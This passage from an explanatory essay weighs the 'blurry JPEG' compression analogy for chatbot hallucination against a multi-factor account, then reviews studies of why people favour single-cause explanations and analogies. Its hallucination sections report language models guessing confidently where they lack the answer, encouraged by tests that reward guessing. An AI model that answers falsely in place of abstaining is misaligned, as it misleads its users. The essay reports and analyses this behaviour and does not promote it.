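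They also trained a small program to read the relevant parts of the model and decide whether it should answer. This raised the accuracy of these decisions by 12.2 percentage points. The program cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so much of the gain may have come from answering more often. Still, the result shows that the models contained information about whether to answer that they did not use in their own decisions.

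### What each account predicts

A false answer requires two things: the model fails to produce the right answer, and it answers anyway. For a set of questions,

$$\text{share answered falsely} = \text{share not answered correctly} \times \text{share of those answered anyway}$$

For example, Live in the Future reports that in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions on a knowledge benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. It gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the rest, or about 38% of all the questions. If it had answered only one in ten of the rest, its share of false answers would have been about 4%, with no change in its knowledge.

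Lossy compression helps explain the first factor, because a model can't give the right answer if it has lost the information. It doesn't explain the second, because a JPEG viewer never leaves part of a picture blank when the detail is doubtful.

The table compares the two accounts on eight observations. "Compression" here means Chiang's version of the analogy.

| Observation | Does compression predict it? | Which other cause predicts it? |
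|---|---|---|
| Models make more mistakes about rare facts than common ones | Yes, if rare facts lose more detail | Facts missing from the training text |
| Models lose facts they were taught as the number of facts grows | Yes | None of the others |
| The same model abstains more when told that errors cost points | No | Incentives to guess |
| Turning on a familiarity signal makes a model invent an answer | No | Misfiring familiarity signals |
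| Models describe species that don't exist | Not clearly, since there is no original to blur | Guessing instead of abstaining |
| A model miscounts the letters in a word it has just been given | No | A poor representation of letters |
| Models repeat popular misconceptions | No, since a perfect copy would repeat them too | Errors in the training text |
| A model gives a different wrong date each time | No, since a JPEG always decodes to the same picture | Guessing among many possible answers |

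The change in abstention is the clearest evidence against compression as the only cause. Only the instructions changed, so the model's stored knowledge was the same throughout. The KARL results are weaker evidence on this point because training may also change the model's stored knowledge.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 invented microbe species. The instructions allowed the models to answer "NA" for unknown species. No model could have stored facts about these microbes, so the correct answer was always "NA". The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models and was 34% overall.

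Differences in how readily the models abstain would explain their error rates more easily than differences in how much they can store. Limited memory could explain why a small model, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, had the highest error rate, but gpt-5-nano had the lowest, at 0.5%, while the larger gpt-5 got 2.5% wrong.

The letter-counting example comes from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The word was in the question, so the model hadn't lost it through compression. Language models process text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by first spelling the word out.

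An account with several causes has an advantage over a single analogy, because its defenders can cite whichever cause fits. Johnson's two opposing rules of thumb had the same advantage. The multi-factor account is therefore best supported where researchers changed one cause at a time and the errors or abstentions changed as predicted. They have done this with the capacity for storing facts, the reward for abstaining, the stated penalty for an error and the familiarity signal. None of these causes alone can explain all four results.

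These experiments don't show how much each cause contributes to false statements in everyday use. If compression produced most of them, Chiang's analogy would be incomplete but still a good approximation. Unlike Treda's possible diseases, the causes also aren't competing explanations. One false answer may come from a lost fact and another from a misread name, and the multi-factor account doesn't require every cause to be present in each one.

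### Better versions of the analogy

Supporters of the compression view can repair some of these failures. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) points out that limited memory alone doesn't explain why models invent facts instead of forgetting them. The paper considers a model that must judge whether statements are true, when the true ones are a tiny share of all plausible statements and follow no pattern.

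They proved that, under a standard measure of error, the most efficient strategy is to give every true statement the same high confidence and to give some false statements exactly that confidence too. If the model has *b* bits of memory per fact, the share of false statements it treats this way is

$$q = 2^{-b}$$

With ten bits per fact, *q* is about one in 1,000. Even that rate produces many errors, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. In one experiment, 10,000 ID numbers out of ten trillion possible ones counted as facts. At that rate, a model would accept nearly ten billion false IDs with the same confidence as the true ones. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that excluded the false IDs would also exclude the true ones.

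Models trained on tasks like this used about 12% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. This version of the analogy predicts confident answers about species that don't exist, which Chiang's version doesn't clearly do.

It is compatible with OpenAI's view that hallucinations are avoidable, though the two seem to conflict. A model would need about 31 bits per fact to remember exactly which 10,000 of the ten trillion IDs are real. Avoiding every error is therefore possible in this example, but it takes about three times the memory of the ten-bit model.

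Guo and Li's version also brings back training as a second cause. Memory limits how well a model can do overall, but training determines which errors it makes. When Guo and Li gave more weight to recognizing true statements, the models accepted more false ones. A model with the same memory can accept fewer false statements if it also rejects more true ones. The improved analogy is therefore a small multi-factor account that combines limited storage with a choice about when to answer.

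Computational Complexity's blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) revises the analogy differently, comparing training to removing the water from orange juice. Training removes the randomness from human writing, and the chatbot adds randomness back when it writes. If so, the details should vary from one attempt to the next, as they did when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. It gave three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

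Chiang's original version is good enough for some purposes, such as warning readers to check quotations, figures and references against their sources. It also correctly suggests that a model will make fewer mistakes if it can look facts up. It is a worse guide for developers, who might conclude from it that teaching a model to abstain is pointless. *Do You Remember?* is right that such training leaves the compression in place, but the "symptom" is the false statements themselves, which the training in KARL made less common.

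Chiang also proposed that the analogy would stop applying when models write text good enough to train other models. Developers already use such text. One of the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, but it still lost facts as the number of facts grew. Meeting Chiang's condition evidently doesn't remove the limits on a model's memory.

### One root or several?

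Some of these causes may share an origin. Anthropic notes that training requires a model to always guess the next word. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Models would then learn to guess first, and training to abstain would only partly suppress the habit. This would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the parts of a model favoring an answer act before the parts favoring abstention, though they didn't trace that pattern to pretraining.

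A habit of guessing produces falsehoods only when the model lacks the right answer. A model with unlimited memory would still get unlisted birthdays wrong if its training rewarded guessing, while a model with very little memory could avoid most falsehoods by declining to answer nearly every question. Limited information and pressure to answer are therefore separate root causes, since neither explains the other. By Pacer and Lombrozo's count, the multi-factor account would have two unexplained causes and the compression analogy one, so the multi-factor account would be only slightly less simple.

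Even two root causes may be too few. The difficulty with letters and the errors in the training text both leave a model without the right answer, but they have different origins and different remedies. Kalai and colleagues' mathematics treats each false statement as a failure to tell valid statements from invalid ones, which gives the errors a common description but not a common cause. Counting these two problems as one root cause would be like counting Morad's disease and a Humel infection as one because both make Treda ill.

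## Do these preferences help one-mechanism analogies for AI win?

If people favor any explanation that names one cause, an analogy for AI behavior such as Chiang's blurry JPEG has an initial advantage over a list of contributing causes, and people may repeat it even when the list is more accurate. A direct test would show people something a chatbot had done, offer them a one-mechanism analogy and a multi-factor account of the same length, and ask which is more likely to be true. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest ones compare analogies with each other, long explanations with short ones, or texts with and without an analogy.

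### The nearest experiments

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and described how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described which tasks suit them. The third presented them as companions with intentions. All participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

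People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos didn't affect these ratings, but they did affect other attitudes, such as trust in the models' answers. A follow-up nine months later with 604 people had the same main result. In that study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

A video of less than five minutes can therefore change what people believe about AI. But each person saw only one way of presenting the models, so the experiment doesn't show which one people would choose. Also, none of the videos explained a behavior by several causes.

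Two studies did let people choose, but not between explanations with different numbers of causes. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people compared pairs of solutions to combinatorial problems and tended to choose the simpler one. Each standard deviation of extra complexity lowered the odds of choosing a solution by 21% to 31%, depending on the measure of complexity. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested full explanations of an autonomous system's actions against contrastive ones, which cover only why it did one thing instead of another. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others.

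An earlier study, *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), did count causes. It used Pacer and Lombrozo's node simplicity, so an explanation with fewer causes was simpler. Blom and colleagues worked with a logic-based system that detects events such as illegal fishing and records each step of its reasoning. They wrote a program that turns this record into an explanation in ordinary English. The program can shorten the explanation by removing repetition and trivial logical steps, by leaving out the general rules that connect facts to conclusions, or by leaving out background knowledge.

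The analysis covered 111 people recruited online, who saw simpler and more complex explanations of the same prediction side by side. They rated how satisfying, complete, trustworthy and detailed each one was, and whether it helped them understand the prediction. For 10 of the 18 pairs, the more complex explanation scored significantly higher on all five questions.

This preference had a limit. When the program left in every logical step, 65% of people said the extra text contained no new information, and the ratings didn't improve. People also saw little point in background facts, such as 35 degrees being hotter than 25, but they valued the rules that connected the facts to the conclusion. One of five defense experts who also took part was glad to have the definition of illegal fishing, because it showed that illegal fishing doesn't have to involve any fish.

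These results seem to count against a general preference for fewer causes in explanations of AI, but the simpler explanations were shortened versions of the complex ones, not alternatives to them. People could accept the longer version without rejecting anything in the shorter one, as with the Reddit answers about China's population. Two of the five questions were about detail and completeness, which favored the explanation that included more. Blom and colleagues measured people's satisfaction, not whether the explanations helped them make decisions.

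### Does an analogy add understanding or only the feeling of it?

An analogy might also win because it makes people feel that they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes felt understanding, which researchers measure by asking people, from actual understanding, which they measure with a task. The two often differ. Most of the controlled research on how analogies affect both kinds of understanding uses science texts, especially ones about geology.

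In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) showed 76 students 28 sentences about geology, with or without the analogies textbooks had used. With analogies, students rated the geological concepts as more familiar (2.90 versus 2.03 out of 5) and expected to understand more of a short text about them (3.24 versus 2.62). Students who were more familiar with the everyday objects in the analogies, such as blankets and sponges, also expected to understand more, especially when the sentences included the analogies. They seem to have transferred that familiarity to the geology.

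Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley found a similar effect with 61 students and 37 short statements in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* One statement compared magma rising through rock to oil rising above vinegar in salad dressing. Students' expected understanding averaged 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without, and no statement scored lower with its analogy. But the students were predicting how well they would understand a text they hadn't read, and the experiment didn't test what they knew.

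In a second experiment, 54 students read the same statements within texts of about 1,000 words. They predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly on each topic, then took the tests. The analogies no longer affected their predictions and didn't improve their scores. On two of the six topics, scores were lower with analogies. Students in both groups expected about 1.2 more correct answers per topic than they got.

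According to Griffin and colleagues, a 2015 paper by Jaeger and Wiley found that analogies did not generally raise how well students thought they understood. The overconfidence it found came mostly from analogies lowering actual understanding, which is a weaker result than the paper's title, *Reading an analogy can cause the illusion of comprehension*, suggests.

Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) likewise found in *When Analogies Harm* that analogies did not change 83 students' average predictions or average scores. But some students became worse at telling which texts they had understood best. With analogies, students who judged their understanding by superficial signs, such as how interesting a text was, did worse at this than those who considered whether they could explain the ideas.

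Newer results from geology courses are mostly negative for simple analogies. *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that simple analogies harmed comprehension and students' judgments of their own learning. *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, reports that simple analogies inflate these judgments without improving understanding, but that elaborating on the analogies with images does improve it. The experiment with long texts doesn't support the claim about inflated judgments.

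One controlled study did use analogies to explain an AI system. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024), 280 people judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed cancer, with advice from a system that was right in 10 of 14 cases. Some read a plain explanation of the advice, for example that a certain pattern of streaks is a definite sign of cancer. Others read the same explanation and then an analogy, for example that a beak is a definite sign of a bird.

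Adding the analogies did not significantly improve people's knowledge of which signs indicated cancer or how understandable they found the system. Only about a quarter of the people who saw an analogy every time found the analogies helpful. One participant compared them to saying "water is wet". When people initially disagreed with the system, their final answers were right 65% of the time with the plain explanation and 51% of the time with the analogy added.

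These analogies didn't describe a mechanism, though. The beak analogy shows only how strong a piece of evidence is. Chiang's photocopier analogy explains how an error comes about, so it is closer to the elaborated analogies that helped geology students, but nobody seems to have tested whether reading it helps people predict a chatbot's mistakes.

Explanations other than analogies can also make people feel that they understand AI. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people got AI recommendations for cooking an egg. Adding an explanation in any of three formats raised their sense of understanding how the machine worked from 3.12 to 3.70 out of 5. A multi-factor account might give a chatbot's readers as strong a sense of understanding as an analogy would.

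### From alien diseases to chatbots

Lombrozo's students had to judge diseases without knowing how often they occurred together. Far fewer chose the single disease once they knew how often the other two occurred together. People explaining a chatbot's mistakes are in a similar position to the students without that information, because nobody can tell them how often a false statement comes from lost information, a gap in the training text or pressure to answer. If people use simplicity to fill in for missing base rates, simplicity should also affect their judgments of AI.

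Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, provide some support for this. They asked 221 Japanese students how likely it was that patients had certain invented diseases. When an explanation named two diseases, the story stated how common it was to have both. In all three versions of the experiment, the number of diseases had no significant effect on the students' estimates. The researchers suggest that stating this figure suppressed the preference for fewer causes, but they didn't test a group without the figure.

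Students' explanations of AI hallucination also suggest that single causes come to mind easily. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) sorted 52 students' answers into five themes. One student wrote that the models hallucinate "because they cant think", another blamed errors in the code, and a third thought the models look up the closest item in their dataset. Each names one cause, but the paper quotes these answers to illustrate its themes, so they may not be typical. People who mention one cause may also accept others if asked about them.

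A preference for one cause matters most when the evidence is weak or unknown to people. Suppose the evidence makes a multi-factor account three times as probable as an analogy. If people choose in proportion to the probabilities, 25% will choose the analogy. A twofold preference for one cause, as in Lombrozo's computer task, doubles the analogy's odds and raises its share to 40%. A fourfold preference raises it to 57%. But if the evidence favors the multi-factor account by 20 to 1, even a fourfold preference raises the analogy's share only to 17%.

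This calculation treats the two accounts as rivals, but they conflict only if the analogy means compression is the only cause. Someone who likes the analogy as a description of one cause among several isn't making a mistake.

Several features of AI should weaken the preference for one cause. For example, people favored a single cause less when causes worked unreliably, and a chatbot can give a different answer each time. But many users may not notice the variation. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, point out that chat interfaces typically show one response to each question, which can hide the role of chance. Someone who has seen only one answer may think the chatbot works reliably.

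People also favored single causes less when explaining social events than physical ones, with robots and other artifacts in between. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that presentation affects where chatbots fall in this range. If the companion video leads people to think of a chatbot as a social partner, it might make them more willing to accept several causes. Nobody has tested this, and people still preferred one cause for social events in Johnson and colleagues' fifth study.

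How the causes combine should matter too, but the laboratory results support opposite predictions for a model's false answers. A model gives a false answer only if it lacks the right answer and responds anyway, and Liquin and Lombrozo found a modest preference for naming one cause when two worked only in combination. But a model can lack the right answer for several reasons, each sufficient by itself, and when causes worked that way, people preferred to name both.

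The preference may also depend on whether people are explaining one mistake or a general tendency. Asking why a chatbot got a particular birthday wrong is like diagnosing one patient. Asking why chatbots make false statements is more like asking why China's population kept growing, since different cases can have different causes. Someone who answers the general question with a single cause has to assume it covers nearly all the cases.

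Describing how causes work also reduces the preference for explanations with fewer causes, which should help a detailed multi-factor account. But it doesn't clearly hurt analogies, because a good analogy describes a mechanism too. The photocopier analogy describes one that readers can picture without learning how a language model works. A list like "training data, incentives and model limitations" names more causes but describes no mechanism, so readers may prefer the analogy for reasons unrelated to the number of causes.

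The laboratory results therefore give some reason to expect one-cause explanations of AI to have an advantage, but not a fourfold one. The features that weaken the preference for one cause rarely reversed it in experiments. But those experiments used explanations that were much more alike than an essay about a photocopier and a technical account of training.

### "Just autocomplete" or "a digital mind"?

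Some popular analogies each name one cause but differ greatly in latent scope. "A chatbot is just autocomplete" compares it to the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message, and predicts plausible text and little else. If "a chatbot is a digital mind" is true, we might expect the chatbot to have intentions, lasting memories and feelings. Most people have never checked for these, so the digital mind analogy has the wider latent scope.

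The table shows how the two preferences would affect three accounts if nothing else mattered.

| Account | Causes named | Unchecked behaviors predicted | Preference for fewer causes | Latent scope bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just autocomplete" | One | Few | Helps | Helps |
| "A digital mind" | One | Many | Helps | Hurts |
| Several causes of false statements | Several | Some for each cause | Hurts | Hurts against a narrower rival |

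A multi-factor account could be at a double disadvantage, because it is more complex and each additional cause usually brings its own predictions. For example, if models guess because tests reward guessing, they should abstain more when wrong answers lose points. Researchers have checked this, but few readers will know the result. The others will see the prediction as unconfirmed, even if it strengthens the account scientifically.

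Shimojo and colleagues varied the number of causes and the scope of explanations in the same experiments to see how the two preferences combine. The effect of one did not depend significantly on the other in any of the six versions. Scope mattered much more than the number of causes. In the three versions without instructions, scope accounted for 20% to 55% of the variation in answers, and the number of causes for less than 1%. In the other three, 211 new students first learned what simplicity and scope mean. Scope then accounted for 7% to 30% of the variation, and the number of causes for about 1% to 3%.

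If the same were true of explanations of AI, the digital mind explanation would be hurt more by its unchecked predictions than it was helped by offering a single cause. But most of the scope effects in this study aren't evidence of latent scope bias, because in two of the three designs the explanation students favored also had more evidence behind it.

For instance, suppose a disease affects 30% of people and always causes two symptoms, each of which independently affects 20% of people without the disease. A patient with both symptoms has a 91% chance of having the disease. If the doctor has confirmed only one symptom and can't check the other, the chance is 68%. Students who gave a higher probability to the patient with both symptoms were right.

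The remaining design is a cleaner test. The doctor had confirmed one symptom in each patient. In one case the disease predicted only that symptom, and in the other it also predicted a symptom the doctor lacked the equipment to check. The two explanations should have received the same probability, but students rated the narrow one higher. Scope accounted for 37% of the variation without instructions and 20% with them. Missing equipment isn't evidence of whether a symptom is present, so Stephan's point about diagnosability doesn't easily explain this result. But students rated all the explanations and then reviewed their answers together, which may have made them look for differences.

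The finding that simplicity and scope act independently is also less certain than it may seem. Simplicity had no detectable effect in the first three versions, so there was little for scope to strengthen or weaken. Each version had only 61 to 89 students, too few to rule out a moderate interaction. The experiment used patients with invented diseases, and nobody has repeated it with explanations of AI.

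People may not think that autocomplete and a digital mind explain a real chatbot's behavior equally well. If a chatbot has just found a mistake in someone's argument, that person may feel that autocomplete can't account for it. The digital mind explanation then has an advantage in manifest scope, which could outweigh any penalty for predictions nobody has checked.

The penalty may sometimes be reasonable. A person can easily test whether a chatbot remembers last week's conversation, and if it doesn't, that counts against a digital mind with lasting memories. Testing whether a chatbot feels tired is much harder, and not knowing isn't evidence either way. But in Johnson's experiments, people favored narrow explanations most strongly when no test could detect the missing effect.

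People's guesses about unchecked behavior may also depend on what they compare a chatbot with. Tiredness is rare among computer programs but common among the people we talk to. In Johnson's robot experiment, participants favored the broad explanation when the unchecked signal was common among robots in general. Presenting a chatbot as a companion could then weaken or reverse the bias against a digital mind. Chen and colleagues' companion video did raise people's estimates of unchecked mental capacities, but it also described the models as having intentions, and viewers may have just believed that description.

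Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" also applies Sober's razor of denial, because it denies that the chatbot's behavior has other causes. Without "just", the description leaves room for them. People often overlook the causes that an explanation rules out, so readers may accept "just" without noticing how much it adds.

### Familiarity, length, trust and prior belief

Analogies may spread for reasons unrelated to simplicity or scope. In the geology experiments, familiar objects made concepts seem more familiar and easier to understand. Comparing a language model to a photocopier or a phone keyboard could have the same effect. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) similarly argues that understanding an algorithm depends on how simple it is to think about, not how simple it is to compute, and that people think about algorithms in terms of concepts.

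An analogy can include several causes. A chatbot could be compared to a student who missed some lessons, forgot others, and guesses on the exam because blank answers earn no marks. This comparison is as familiar as the photocopier, but it includes three causes of false answers. If people liked both equally, familiarity would explain the appeal of analogies better than the number of causes would.

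*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes another comparison to more than one familiar thing. It likens large models to libraries, because they give people access to what others have written, and to markets and bureaucracies, because they reorganize that information. The review warns that metaphors such as "alien intelligence" can mislead the public and scientists, and that no metaphor is a complete description.

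A preference for simplicity also can't explain why one single-cause analogy beats another. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports the public's own metaphors for AI, including a brain, a know-it-all friend, the Industrial Revolution and a wolf in sheep's clothing. Each compares AI to one thing, so a preference for fewer causes doesn't favor any of them.

Brevity doesn't explain the geology results, although short explanations are easier to repeat. In Griffin and colleagues' experiment with short statements, the analogies raised expected understanding even though each added about nine words. Longer answers can even have an advantage. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research showing that the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in it regardless of its quality.

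In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people found summaries of scientific papers clearer when the wording was simpler, and felt they understood more, but rated them as less intelligent. An essayist's analogy may therefore please readers who want to understand a chatbot, but those who want an expert's opinion may be impressed by a technical list of causes.

People may also accept an analogy because they trust whoever offers it. Blom and colleagues note that in the Reddit research, people rated explanations more highly when they thought the writer was an expert. But trust is hard to separate from the feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations of AI decisions raised people's sense of understanding, and those whose sense of understanding rose more also came to trust the AI more. The researchers caution that this doesn't show understanding caused the trust.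 In He and colleagues' study, people who found the analogies more helpful also trusted the system more, but they may have liked the analogies because they already trusted it.

Prior beliefs may matter as much as any of these. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants favored explanations of algorithmic decisions that fit what they already knew or believed. Some disliked explanations that cited demographics such as gender or age, because they thought these shouldn't matter to the decision. Similarly, someone who already thinks chatbots are overrated is likely to find "just autocomplete" convincing, and someone who confides in a chatbot every evening is likely to prefer "a digital mind". Both analogies name one cause, so the difference would come from the two people's prior beliefs.
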